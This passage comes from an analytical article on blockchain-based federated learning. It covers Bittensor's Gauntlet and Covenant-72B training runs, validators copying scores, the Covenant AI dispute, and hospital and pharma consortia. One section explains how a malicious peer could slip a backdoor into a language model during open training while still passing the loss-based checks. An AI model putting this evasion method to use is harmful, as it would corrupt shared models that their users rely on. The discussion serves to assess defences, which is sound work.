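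Both ledgers are fast enough for 50 hospitals, but neither can support a million phones without a design change, such as grouping clients so that only one transaction per group reaches the ledger.

### When the delay matters

Balla and Lalis give a formula for how long a round waits on a proof-of-stake ledger:

delay ≈ (B + k) × slot length / p

The blockchain delay in a round is (B + k) × s / p, where B is the number of steps that each need a block, k is the number of further blocks that participants wait for before they trust an entry, s is the slot length and p is the chance that a slot produces a block. If a round has four steps, participants wait for ten further blocks, slots last 12 seconds and 63% of them produce a block, the delay is 14 × 12 / 0.63 seconds, or about 4.4 minutes. The formula counts the ten-block wait only once. A client that waits for its ticket before training and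 a coordinator that waits for the updates before averaging would each add another ten-block wait.

A 4.4-minute wait matters less the longer clients train. The table shows how much longer a round takes with one wait of each length.

| Training time per round | 0.5 s (Fabric) | 12 s (one Ethereum block) | 4.4 min (example above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% | 120% | 2,650% |
| 10 minutes | 0.1% | 2% | 44% |
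| 10 hours | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.7% |

A public ledger would add little delay for hospitals that train for hours between exchanges, even if they waited 13 minutes for Ethereum to make each block final. In a system like Biscotti, which runs one training step per round, waiting for even a single Ethereum block would take too long. Designers can therefore save more time by giving clients more local work per round than by choosing a faster ledger, although long local training makes clients' models drift apart if their data differ.

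Taherpour and Wang found a similar pattern in simulations with 5 to 30 nodes and artificial network delays. Rounds of the image task took 7.7 to 8.9 seconds with ZK-HybridFL's ledger and 9.1 to 10.2 seconds with Blade-FL's proof of work. Language-model rounds took about 46 and 52 seconds respectively, so the slower ledger added proportionally less time. These figures depend on the difficulty of the simulated puzzle, which an operator could change.

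Clients can also offset some of the delay by starting to train before the ledger has confirmed their ticket. If the ledger doesn't confirm the ticket, that work is wasted, which is a small loss when a round takes ten seconds but a large one when it takes ten hours.

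## Open networks that pay for model updates

The prototypes described so far ran without real payments, so they can't show how people behave when money is at stake. Bittensor, a permissionless blockchain network, pays people for AI work in a token called TAO, which they can sell. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). The network consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of work with its own rules. Miners do the AI work, validators score it, and both receive payment through the ledger.

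*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the scoring system Subnet 3 used to pay miners for training language models together over the internet. Steeves and Sam Dare are co-authors. Dare's company ran the subnet and later left Bittensor in a public dispute with Steeves. The miners, called peers in the paper, contribute computing power and train on public text. This isn't strictly federated learning, because nobody has private data to protect. But peers exchange updates much as federated clients do, and the network needs a way to value updates from strangers.

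### How Gauntlet scores an update

In each round, every peer trains its copy of the model and uploads a compressed update within a short time window. A validator then measures the model's loss (how badly it predicts text) with and without that update:

loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model, Δ the update, D a random sample of the training data and β a small step size. If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.990, the score is 0.010. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

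These scores are too erratic to set payments directly. A peer that does the same thing in two consecutive rounds can get very different scores, and the validator has time to test only a few peers per round. But the ranking within a round is informative, because peers that processed more data tended to score higher. Gauntlet therefore ranks the peers it tests in each round and uses the ranks to update their ratings in OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

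As in AuditFL, the loss score alone would reward peers that copied someone else's update or sent the same one under two names. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the data in every round. An update should reduce the loss most on the text that produced it, so the validator compares the loss score on the assigned portion with the score on random data:

μ ← γ · μ + (1 − γ) · sign(score on assigned data − score on random data)

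The sign is +1 or −1, and γ controls how slowly μ changes. A peer that passes nine tests out of ten ends up with a μ of about 0.8. A copier passes about half the time by luck, so its μ stays near zero. Because only the sign counts, a peer might still pass by adding a little training on its own portion to a copied update. Lidin and colleagues don't discuss this.

Checks that need less computation catch late, missing or malformed updates. Peers also send two parameter values from each block of the model, which the validator uses to check whether their copy is more than about three steps out of date. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its value. The published rule seems to help a peer whose μ is already negative, because multiplying by 0.75 raises it toward zero.

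### From scores to pay

A peer's overall score is μ times its rating. Its share of the pay is

payⱼ = (scoreⱼ − lowest score)² / Σᵤ (scoreᵤ − lowest score)²

Suppose that four peers have scores of 10, 6, 0 and −2.

| Peer | Score | Margin over the lowest | Share without squaring | Share with squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 55% | 68% |
| B | 6 | 8 | 36% | 30% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 9% | 2% |
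| D | −2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

C could be a copier whose μ is zero. It still earns something because D did worse, but squaring makes the amount small.

Lidin and colleagues square each peer's margin over the lowest score to encourage people to run one strong peer instead of many weak ones. The larger exponent in AuditFL has the same purpose. Someone with ten GPUs earns more by running one peer instead of ten only if pooling the GPUs makes the margin more than √10 (about 3.2) times as large. It isn't obvious that the margin would grow that much, because the rating reflects rank, not the amount of work.

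A separate rule decides whose updates change the model. In the first live run, the 15 highest-scoring peers each got a weight of 1/15, and everyone else got zero.

### Why the tests need public data

A validator can run the assigned-data test because it has the same text as the peers and knows which portion each one should have used. In a group of hospitals, nobody outside a hospital can check whether an update fits that hospital's records better than other data. A validator could still measure the loss on a public test set, as Blade-FL's nodes do, but clients could tune their updates to that set. Gauntlet also scales all updates to the same length, assuming that peers draw their data from the same source. A hospital with unusual patients would break that assumption.

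Because the data are public, peers also don't have to hide their updates. Each peer writes them to its own cloud storage and posts the access keys on the blockchain, where validators periodically post their scores. The cloud service records when each file arrived, but all the traffic depends on that service. Lidin and colleagues don't describe putting hashes of the updates on the ledger, as AuditFL does, so an auditor repeating a test later has to trust that the peers kept their files unchanged.

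Gauntlet also has something close to a coordinator, because the validator with the most stake supplies the list of top peers and the saved models from which newcomers start. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and say a later version could decentralise it.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another Bittensor subnet, which checks the work itself. Each miner trains only a slice of the model, assigned by a central "orchestrator", so nobody needs a machine that can hold all of it. Validators secretly pick miners, repeat part of their training and compare the results. Miners earn a fixed amount for each piece of work. This design comes closer to showing that miners did the computation they claimed, but it gives them no room to improve the training method, whereas Gauntlet pays for any update that reduces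 the loss. Validators also need access to the data to repeat the work.

### A first run with 1.2 billion parameters

In the first live run, anyone could register with any hardware. The peers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds on FineWebEdu, a public collection of web text. Validators tested five peers per round, and the network paid in real tokens.

Lidin and colleagues compared the open network's model with one they trained centrally on the same dataset for the same number of steps. The two scored almost the same on three multiple-choice tests. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, while the open network's model scored 71.4% on PIQA and 59.2% on ARC-Easy, against 71.9% and 58.9% for the centrally trained model.

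The central model used 120 billion tokens (word fragments). Lidin and colleagues couldn't measure how many the peers used but estimate 100 to 200 billion. The open run learned faster in its first half, which they take as a sign that payment encouraged peers to process more data. If so, the network may have needed up to two thirds more data than the central model to reach about the same result. They don't say what the run cost.

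### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, Dare's company, by then called Covenant AI, reported a model with 60 times as many parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) write in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 peers contributed to it. They give 70 as a minimum because registered identities can change hands, but one person can also hold several identities. Anyone could join if they could buy or rent a machine with at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre processors.

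Each round, a peer trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so its processors spent 94.5% of the time training. To keep the exchange short, peers sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, rounded each to two bits, and carried most of the remainder over to the next round. At this pace, the run's 6,190 rounds would have taken about three months.

The reported connection speeds are too slow for the 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. With their 146-fold compression, one update to this model is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 takes about ten minutes. Training would then fill less than 70% of each round. The 70 seconds would be roughly right if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times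 as fast. BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an article by a blockchain vendor, describes the miners as anonymous people on home internet connections, which seems unlikely given the hardware and speeds.

The 94.5% figure also excludes discarded work. On average, 24.4 peers sent updates per round, and the model used 16.9 of them. If every active peer trained for the full 20 minutes, about 31% of the computing went unused. Some of this was intentional, because the organisers wanted spare peers to replace any that dropped out. But the limit was 20 updates per round, so on average three places stayed empty while seven or eight submissions went unused. Lidin and colleagues say that these submissions failed checks or looked poor, but don't report how many came from cheats and how many from honest peers with technical problems.

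### How good the large model is

The table compares Covenant-72B with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, both of which were trained in data centres. The figures are percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice tests. The second column shows Covenant-72B before a short final phase of training on selected data.

| Test | Covenant-72B before the final phase | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
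|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B leads LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by 67.1 to 65.6, but trails on five of the other six tests. It was also three points behind on MMLU until the final training phase, which used about 1% of the training tokens, including instructions, code and mathematics.

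Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully control the comparison. The models differ in their data, training recipes and how they split text into tokens. LLaMA-2-70B also trained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 1.1 trillion for Covenant-72B. Without a model of the same size trained centrally on the same data, nobody can tell how much training over an open network raised or lowered the model's quality.

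The result is still well beyond those of earlier training runs over the internet. INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters and accepted only approved participants, scored 32.7 on MMLU. However, the newer model isn't impressive by 2026 standards. Clark (2026) writes in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, that people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but that it might be "a bit old fashioned" now.

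### Attacks that nobody staged

Both runs show that open, paid training can produce a working model. They are much weaker evidence about sabotage, because nobody planned an attack and measured the damage. For Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues simulated a peer that processed twice the usual data and one that had fallen three rounds behind. Both peers' ratings differed from an ordinary peer's, but neither peer was malicious.

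They also acknowledge that a peer can send one very bad update before its rating drops. To limit the damage, they scale every update to the same length, so a peer can't dominate by sending enormous numbers. In the smaller run, they kept only the sign of each parameter's combined update, so every parameter moved by the same small step up or down. One malicious peer could still choose the direction for any parameter where the other 14 peers' updates nearly cancelled out. For the larger run, they scaled updates by the median length and left out the sign step.

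They report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious peers, but give no figures. A backdoor would be harder to catch, because an attacker could train properly on its assigned data, add the backdoor and still get a good loss score. Random web text would rarely contain the trigger. Some peers probably did try to cheat for tokens, but someone who wants to damage the model may not care about pay.

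### Whose scores count

Several validators can score the same miners, and Bittensor combines their scores with a procedure called Yuma consensus. If a validator scores a miner above the highest level supported by validators who together hold at least half of the stake, the procedure ignores the excess.

| Validator | Share of stake | Score | Score after the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
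| Y | 35% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Z | 25% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

X and Z together hold 65% of the stake and both give at least 0.30, so 0.30 becomes the limit. Z can't inflate the miner's pay by itself. If Z held more than half of the stake, its 0.90 would count in full.

The protection therefore depends on how widely the stake is spread. Lui and Sun (2025) examined this in *Bittensor Protocol*, using daily records for all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could together reach 51% of the stake.

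These figures include miners, who may have little reason to hold stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Validators can also hold stake delegated by others, so the figures may reflect control of votes more than ownership of tokens.

Rewards were less concentrated, with the top 1% receiving about 24% in the median subnet, but they followed stake more closely than performance. Lui and Sun measured this with correlations, where 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For miners, reward had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake and 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. For validators, the correlations were 0.8 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.5 with performance.

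The validators' result is partly intentional, since Bittensor pays them in proportion to stake. The miners' result is harder to interpret. Lui and Sun write that a miner's own stake drives its earnings, but stake doesn't appear in the miners' payment formula they reproduce. Successful miners who leave their earnings in the network would produce the same correlation. The study also measures a miner's performance by the validators' own trust score, so it can't show whether validators recognised good work.

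To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, attackers would then have needed about 20% of the wallets instead of 1% to 2%. But a large holder could get around the cap by dividing its stake among several wallets (a Sybil attack).

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, and their data end on 12 February 2025, the day before a major change to the token rules. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how much TAO each subnet received. Since the change, each subnet has had its own token, and trading in these tokens influences the subnets' income. Newer figures in FalconX's *State of Bittensor* show 128 subnets with about 20% of circulating TAO staked to them, but they don't measure concentration. The analyst who wrote the report owns a business that tracks subnets.

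### Copying other validators' scores

Testing miners takes computing power, and validators discovered that they could earn more without doing it. Yuma consensus pays validators more when their scores agree with the stake-weighted consensus. Suppose three honest validators with equal stake test a miner and give it scores of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.23, which makes the consensus limit 0.20. A fourth validator can calculate this limit from the published scores and submit 0.20 without testing the miner. Its score then agrees with the consensus more closely than those of two of the honest validators.

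Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, an official guide last updated in August 2026, acknowledges that many large weight copiers earned more per token than any single honest validator. If enough validators copy, only a few still test the miners, and bad miners keep their places longer.

To counter copying, Bittensor has validators submit their scores encrypted. The ledger reveals the scores after a set number of periods of about 1.2 hours each, so anyone who copies them gets only old ones. The method resembles the commitments that Witt and colleagues use to stop clients from copying one another's labels.

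*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by Bittensor's developer Opentensor, proposed hiding validators' scores for a time so that copying them paid less. It simulated a copier with 5% of the stake in each of 30 subnets, using less than two days of past data. With a long enough delay, the copier's return per token fell below the median validator's in 20 subnets. In the other ten, it stayed at or above the median even when the scores were hidden for about a day.

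Copying also remained worthwhile in all 30, because a copier's return never fell below 82% of the median. Below that level, a copier would do better to delegate its own tokens, since validators keep 18% of what they earn on tokens that other people delegate to them. The paper's proof that copying can lose money covers a single round in a constructed case where the right scores change at random.

The guide calls copying "impossible" under this system, but it also says that nothing can prevent copying if miners' rankings barely change. This could be a particular problem for a subnet like Gauntlet's, because it smooths its ratings over many rounds to keep them stable. Longer delays mean that new miners wait longer for recognition and may lose their place before they get it. For work whose quality nobody can check later, the paper suggests peer prediction instead.

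### Covenant AI leaves

On 9 April 2026, about a month after the report on Covenant-72B, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled the three people who must approve network upgrades and made changes without consulting anyone. Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own channels, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure the company.

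TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. TAO Daily, which covers the Bittensor community, reports in *Bittensor isn't going anywhere. Neither is Const* that Dare sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10 million, when leaving. Const is Steeves's online name.

Steeves denied the accusations the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports. He said he had no power to suspend payments and had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets weren't running. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the claim about infrastructure meant. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled network upgrades.

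The two accounts of the payments conflict less than they seem to. Steeves acknowledged that his sales changed the subnets' income, as every trade does under the 2025 rules. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling, without special privileges. Neither article shows how much his sales changed the subnets' income.

Other subnet owners stayed. One of them, Durbin of the Chutes subnet, offered to help teams put their funds into smart contracts so that no founder could act alone, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*.

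Steeves's answer was a system called conviction, which ties ownership of a subnet to locked tokens. BlockEden's *Bittensor's Conviction Mechanism* (2026) dates the system's announcement to 14 April. The code had existed since the 2025 rule change, but the developers hadn't switched it on, according to TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday’s Novelty Search*. Investors can see when an owner starts to unlock tokens, which gives them time to sell first. Steeves used the system himself on 31 May to signal that he was staying.

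In principle, conviction also lets others take over a subnet by locking more tokens than its owner. *Conviction Will Be Quiet*, a newsletter from Manifold Labs, a company active on Bittensor, argues that this will rarely happen. A challenger must publicly lock 10% of the subnet's stake for two months, and its claim then grows slowly, while the owner can match it at any time with immediate effect. Manifold Labs expects challenges to succeed mainly where the owner has few tokens and little support. One critic quoted by TAO Daily objected that the rule burdens founders, who often keep only 9% to 12% of their subnet's payments, and wouldn't stop the behaviour it targets.

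Conviction covers the ownership of subnets but does not address Dare's main complaint, which is about who can change the network's rules. That complaint matters for any design that relies on a ledger to enforce payment. Stake and consensus protect the record, but a small group that can upgrade the network can also change what the ledger pays for.

Covenant AI had released its model under an open licence, so people can still use it. Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, rebuilt Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic, which put him in charge of the network's best-known training project. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* quotes him promising a model with a trillion parameters, and BlockEden reported in April that the community hoped to train it in roughly four weeks. The 24-billion-parameter model in the headline is about a fortieth of that size.

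## Consortia of hospitals and companies, and whether they need a blockchain

Bittensor pays strangers, so it needs tokens, stake and a public ledger. Hospitals and drug companies that train a model together usually know one another and sign a contract first. Two of the best-known projects of this kind, Swarm Learning and MELLODDY, began with plans to use a blockchain. Their published results don't depend on it, and the developers of the software behind MELLODDY have since removed the ledger.

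### Swarm Learning's ledger

Swarm Learning lets hospitals train a shared model without a permanent coordinator. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues introduced it in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Nature, 2021). Many of them work at German research centres and several at the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose software they used.

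Members use the permissioned ledger mainly to enrol new hospitals and elect a leader. A new hospital enrols through a smart contract, receives the current model and trains it on its own records. When the hospitals have trained for the agreed amount, they exchange parameters, and the leader merges them into a new model for the next round. The leader acts as a coordinator, but only until the members elect another one.

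The software can merge parameters by average, weighted average, median, minimum or maximum. The paper gives the weighted average as

merged P = Σₖ (Wₖ · Pₖ) / (n · Σₖ Wₖ)

where Pₖ is hospital k's parameter, Wₖ its weight and n the number of hospitals. The n shouldn't be there. If three hospitals all have a parameter of 3 and a weight of 1, the formula gives 9 / 9 = 1 instead of 3. The software presumably leaves it out, since the merged models worked.

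### What the hospitals would gain

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested the method on four medical tasks. Three used transcriptomes, measurements of how active each gene is in a blood sample.

| Task | Data | Result for Swarm Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | over 12,000 blood samples | Better than every single site, and close or equal to a model trained on all the data in one place |
| Tuberculosis | 1,999 blood samples | Better than every single site, and about equal to central training |
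| Lung findings | 95,831 chest X-rays | Better than every single site |
| COVID-19 | two sets of 2,143 and 2,400 blood samples | Better than sites with few cases, and about equal to central training |

Sharing a model helped most when a site had little data of its own. When Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues divided the same tuberculosis samples among six sites instead of three, each site's own model got worse, but the shared model didn't. When every site had plenty of COVID-19 cases, all the models did very well and sharing added little.

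In most of these tests, the researchers simulated the sites by dividing existing datasets among 3 to 32 software containers, all running on two HPE servers. The most realistic test used blood samples from six European medical centres. Each centre's own model failed on patients from the other centres, while the shared model could classify them. This test also ran on the same two servers, so it shows the value of combining data from different hospitals but not whether their IT departments could run the network.

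None of these results depends on the ledger. The average of three sets of parameters is the same whether a smart contract elects the leader or the hospitals take turns. The researchers compared Swarm Learning with single sites and with central training, but not with federated learning run by an ordinary coordinator. They also write that the blockchain gives robust protection against dishonest participants, but they did not test an attack. The ledger can keep out an unapproved hospital, but if an approved hospital sends poisoned parameters, the leader will average them in with the rest.

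Later medical work has kept the method. *SwarmMAP*, from February 2026, uses HPE's software to label cell types in genetic data, with three separate peers representing three institutions. It weights each peer in proportion to the size of its dataset. The stated reason is to keep large datasets from dominating, but proportional weights increase their influence. One of the software's five components manages HPE's licences, so a network without a central coordinator still depends on a single supplier. *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*, from October 2026, examines how much a new member benefits the whole network, a question the admission contract doesn't settle.

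### MELLODDY's ten companies

In MELLODDY (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery), a three-year, partly EU-funded project, ten drug companies trained models that predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020), from the French AI company Owkin, lists Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis among them. Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) reported that Owkin and the Substra Foundation would contribute a distributed ledger, or "blockchain light", to help the partners keep control.

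Galtier and Marini (2019) describe Substra, software in which every member holds an identical copy of a ledger that lists all past, current and scheduled operations. To train a model, a member submits an entry naming the dataset, the algorithm and the starting model. A smart contract accepts the entry only if that member has permission to use all three. The training then runs on the dataset owner's machine, so the data stay there.

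The new model inherits only the permissions shared by the dataset, algorithm and starting model used to train it. If the dataset is open to companies A, B and C, the algorithm to B, C and D, and the starting model to everyone, only B and C may use the new model. The ledger can show who requested each computation and that the rules allowed it, but it doesn't prove that the owner's machine did the training correctly.

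It isn't clear whether the ten companies ever used this ledger in their training runs. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), the paper on the project's platform, describes an "orchestrator" that hands out tasks, checks permissions and stores non-sensitive records. The orchestrator can run either centrally or on a ledger, and the paper doesn't specify which version MELLODDY used. The project's final report to the EU, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, mentions the ledger only in the project's name.

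### What protected the companies' data

MELLODDY relied on more ordinary protections. Each company kept its data in its own cloud account, and Owkin ran the account that combined the updates. An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the platform, and security experts from every company reviewed the code before all ten approved it. After that, at least three companies had to review any change.

The companies also used secure aggregation with an additional mask, which hid even the total from the coordinator. In the earlier example, the coordinator learned only that the updates from A, B and C add up to 4. If the three also share a secret number, such as 10, and each adds it to its update, the coordinator gets 34. The companies then subtract 30 to recover the 4.

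Masking was necessary because an attacker who had a single company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. With masking, a curious member may still find out that somebody used the compound, but not who. However, if a company leaves, the others can compare the totals before and after and attribute the difference to it. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* recommends a legal remedy of letting companies join or leave only in groups.

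The security analysis left out poisoning on the grounds that a company that sabotaged the shared model would damage its own copy more than anyone else's. Dorner and colleagues' work on competitors casts doubt on this, because a client that adds noise to its updates can avoid damaging its own copy. The audited software would make this harder, but a ledger wouldn't detect it.

### How much the companies gained

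The project used far more data than any academic test. *MELLODDY* (2022), its scientific paper, reports that the companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules, and that all ten improved their models. The platform paper reports that the shared models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% better at estimating how active they are. They also made confident predictions for a 10% wider range of molecules.

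The first two percentages measure how much of the gap to a perfect score the shared model closed, so the gains in score are smaller than they sound. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the companies' own starting scores at 0.6 to 0.8 for classification and 0.3 to 0.4 for estimation, where 1 is perfect.

| Type of prediction | Company's own model | Gap to perfect | Share closed | Shared model |
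|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4% | 0.712 |
| Estimation | 0.35 | 0.65 | 2% | 0.363 |

The gains were larger for tests of toxicity and of how the body processes a drug. The third year's computing cost $1.189 million, or about $119,000 per company, a small sum for the drug industry. Nobody had to pay the companies for their data, because each could use the improved predictions. Paying by contribution would also have been difficult, because secure aggregation hides how much each company contributed.

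As with Swarm Learning, the improvement comes from training on more data. An ordinary server that added up the same masked updates would have produced the same models.

### Substra drops the ledger

Substra's ledger ran on Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned blockchain. The component that set up the Fabric network, *hlf-k8s*, was archived on 5 February 2024, and version 0.34.0 was the last to use it. According to Substra's *Releases*, the documentation for version 0.35.0 no longer mentions the ledger mode. The later orchestrator, which Substra describes as the "single source of truth" for its member organisations, keeps its records in an ordinary Postgres database when it runs on its own.

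The developers evidently thought their users could do without a ledger, but the release notes don't give a reason, so it is unclear whether cost, complexity or lack of demand persuaded them. A database can enforce the same permission rules as a smart contract if the members trust whoever runs it. On the old ledger, no member could have changed the rules or the history alone.

### How contracts change the problem

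A consortium that checks identities before admitting anyone prevents Sybil attacks, because each company has one vote and can't invent other companies to get more. In their design for paying clients, Witt and colleagues suggest that anonymous clients might have to put down a financial stake, but that an operator could instead admit only clients it already knows.

Members of a consortium also have less need for tokens. If they want the model for themselves, they already have a reason to take part, and if money has to change hands, they can send invoices. In the inequality for deposits, a cheat risks losing its reward R and its deposit D. For a named hospital, D can include damages, exclusion from the project and harm to its reputation, which it can't escape by opening a new account. But a contract doesn't raise p, the chance that someone detects the cheating, because knowing who sent an update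 doesn't reveal whether it is poisoned.

Whether most members are honest is also easier to judge in a consortium, since members only have to estimate how many of a few named organisations might cheat. But with so few members, one cheating member can be a large share of the total. The table assumes that each member runs one machine and sends one update per round. Raft doesn't protect against cheating members, and a Byzantine vote usually needs the total membership to be more than three times the number of cheating members.

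| Members | Crashes that Raft tolerates | Cheats that a Byzantine vote tolerates | Cheats that Krum tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Neither consensus nor a filter on model updates gives much protection to three hospitals that worry about one another cheating. With ten companies, both methods could tolerate three cheating members.

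Hyperledger Fabric added a Byzantine vote in version 3.0. In LF Decentralized Trust's announcement, Fabric maintainer David Enyeart says consortium members can now share the job of ordering entries without having to trust any single organisation.

### Keeping a record without consensus

Sceptics accept that members may need a record that nobody can secretly alter, but argue that a simpler system can provide one. Gabrielli and colleagues say designers should add a blockchain only for a concrete need that simpler coordination and cryptography can't meet.

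The simplest alternative is a log with signatures. Suppose hospitals A, B and C train with a coordinator:

1. Each hospital signs the hash of its update and sends it with the update.
2. The coordinator returns a signed receipt that includes the round number.
3. At the end of the round, the coordinator sends everyone a list of the updates it used, the hash of the new model and the hash of the previous list.
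4. Each hospital checks its own entry, signs the list and keeps a copy.

If the coordinator leaves out C's update, C has a receipt that contradicts the list. If the coordinator rewrites an earlier round, the new version doesn't match the hospitals' copies and lacks their signatures. Chowdhury and colleagues compared a blockchain with a simple log that a dishonest server could rewrite, and these checks remove that weakness.

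If the coordinator refuses to give C a receipt, C can send its signed hash to A and B, who can then refuse to sign the list. A hospital could also delay training by refusing to sign for no good reason, so the contract needs a deadline and someone to settle disputes. Lawyers do part of what consensus does on a ledger, which is practical for three hospitals but not for thousands of strangers.

### Public transparency logs

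If outsiders need to check the record, the operator can use a transparency log, a method that browser makers rely on to expose fraudulent website certificates. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. It signs and publishes that final hash, which changes if anyone alters any entry. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies only the hashes needed to recompute the final one. For a log of a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that the operator has only added entries since yesterday.

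A dishonest operator can still show one version of the log to A and another to B, and each will look consistent. A and B notice only if they compare final hashes, so some logs have independent witnesses who sign the hash they saw. Consensus is designed to prevent two versions, whereas a transparency log lets participants detect them afterwards. For hospitals that train for hours per round and can take one another to court, detection may well be enough.

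Google uses a log of this kind in confidential federated analytics, a relative of federated learning that collects statistics from phones, such as which new words people type on Google's Gboard keyboard. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe the underlying design in *Confidential Federated Computations*. Phones encrypt their data so that only approved programs in trusted hardware can decrypt it. Google makes the code public and registers the programs in Rekor, a public transparency log, so outsiders can check what software could process the data. The log covers the software but not each phone's contribution, so it wouldn't help anyone find a phone that sent false data.

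Trusted hardware can also produce the record, as in ExclaveFL, where a security chip signs each step of the training. MELLODDY's outside audit is the least technical option. It covered the platform and its code, so members could learn from it what the system should do, but not what it did in a particular round, which a log or signed record shows.

### When no operator is acceptable to everyone

All these alternatives need somebody to run the log or the server. The best argument for a shared ledger is that members may not agree on who should do this. Competing companies may not want a rival to decide whose entries to accept, and public hospitals in different countries may not be able to hand that power to a foreign firm. Signatures let members detect a false entry, but they can't make an operator accept a true one or keep the service running after the project ends. If members run a ledger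 jointly, the rest can carry on when one refuses to cooperate. Smart contracts can also block a forbidden training task before it starts, and no single administrator can switch the rule off.

Competitors can often agree on an operator, as drug companies have done. The ten companies in MELLODDY let Owkin combine their updates, provided that the updates were masked and the code was audited. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, Eli Lilly, itself a competitor, now runs TuneLab, a platform that gives other companies access to Lilly's models and in return lets Lilly train the models on their data. The same article describes the FAITE pilot, in which five companies are testing federated learning for biologic drugs such as antibodies.

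A ledger doesn't remove every central party, because somebody still has to write and update its software. In Bittensor, the dispute was about who controlled the upgrades. A consortium can settle this by contract, for instance by requiring several members to approve each change, as MELLODDY did for its platform. But a consortium that can agree on that may also be able to agree on who keeps a log.

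### What the systematic reviews find

Witt and colleagues give the harshest assessment of readiness. Their 2022 review, *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks*, covered systems that combine federated learning with a blockchain and payments. Their later paper on peer prediction cites the review for the judgement that none of these frameworks is ready for production, and they name heavy computation and storage as the main obstacles. They build such systems themselves, so their judgement is informed, but the later paper repeats it without a new count of the frameworks.

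Wang and colleagues' 2026 review of medical uses sounds more enthusiastic and calls the combination "transformative", but it also describes the field as "nascent" and held back by technical limits, unsolved privacy problems and barriers to implementation. The review included only papers that reported a design, an evaluation or a case study, so its total of 111 measures research activity rather than hospital use.

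Gabrielli and colleagues' survey can't settle the question either, because it leaves out systems with a central coordinator. Reviews of published papers may also miss systems that companies run privately. Still, a hospital network that used a blockchain to train a model for routine care would have good reason to say so publicly. The best-known candidates are Swarm Learning, whose main study simulated its network, and MELLODDY, whose use of a ledger is uncertain.

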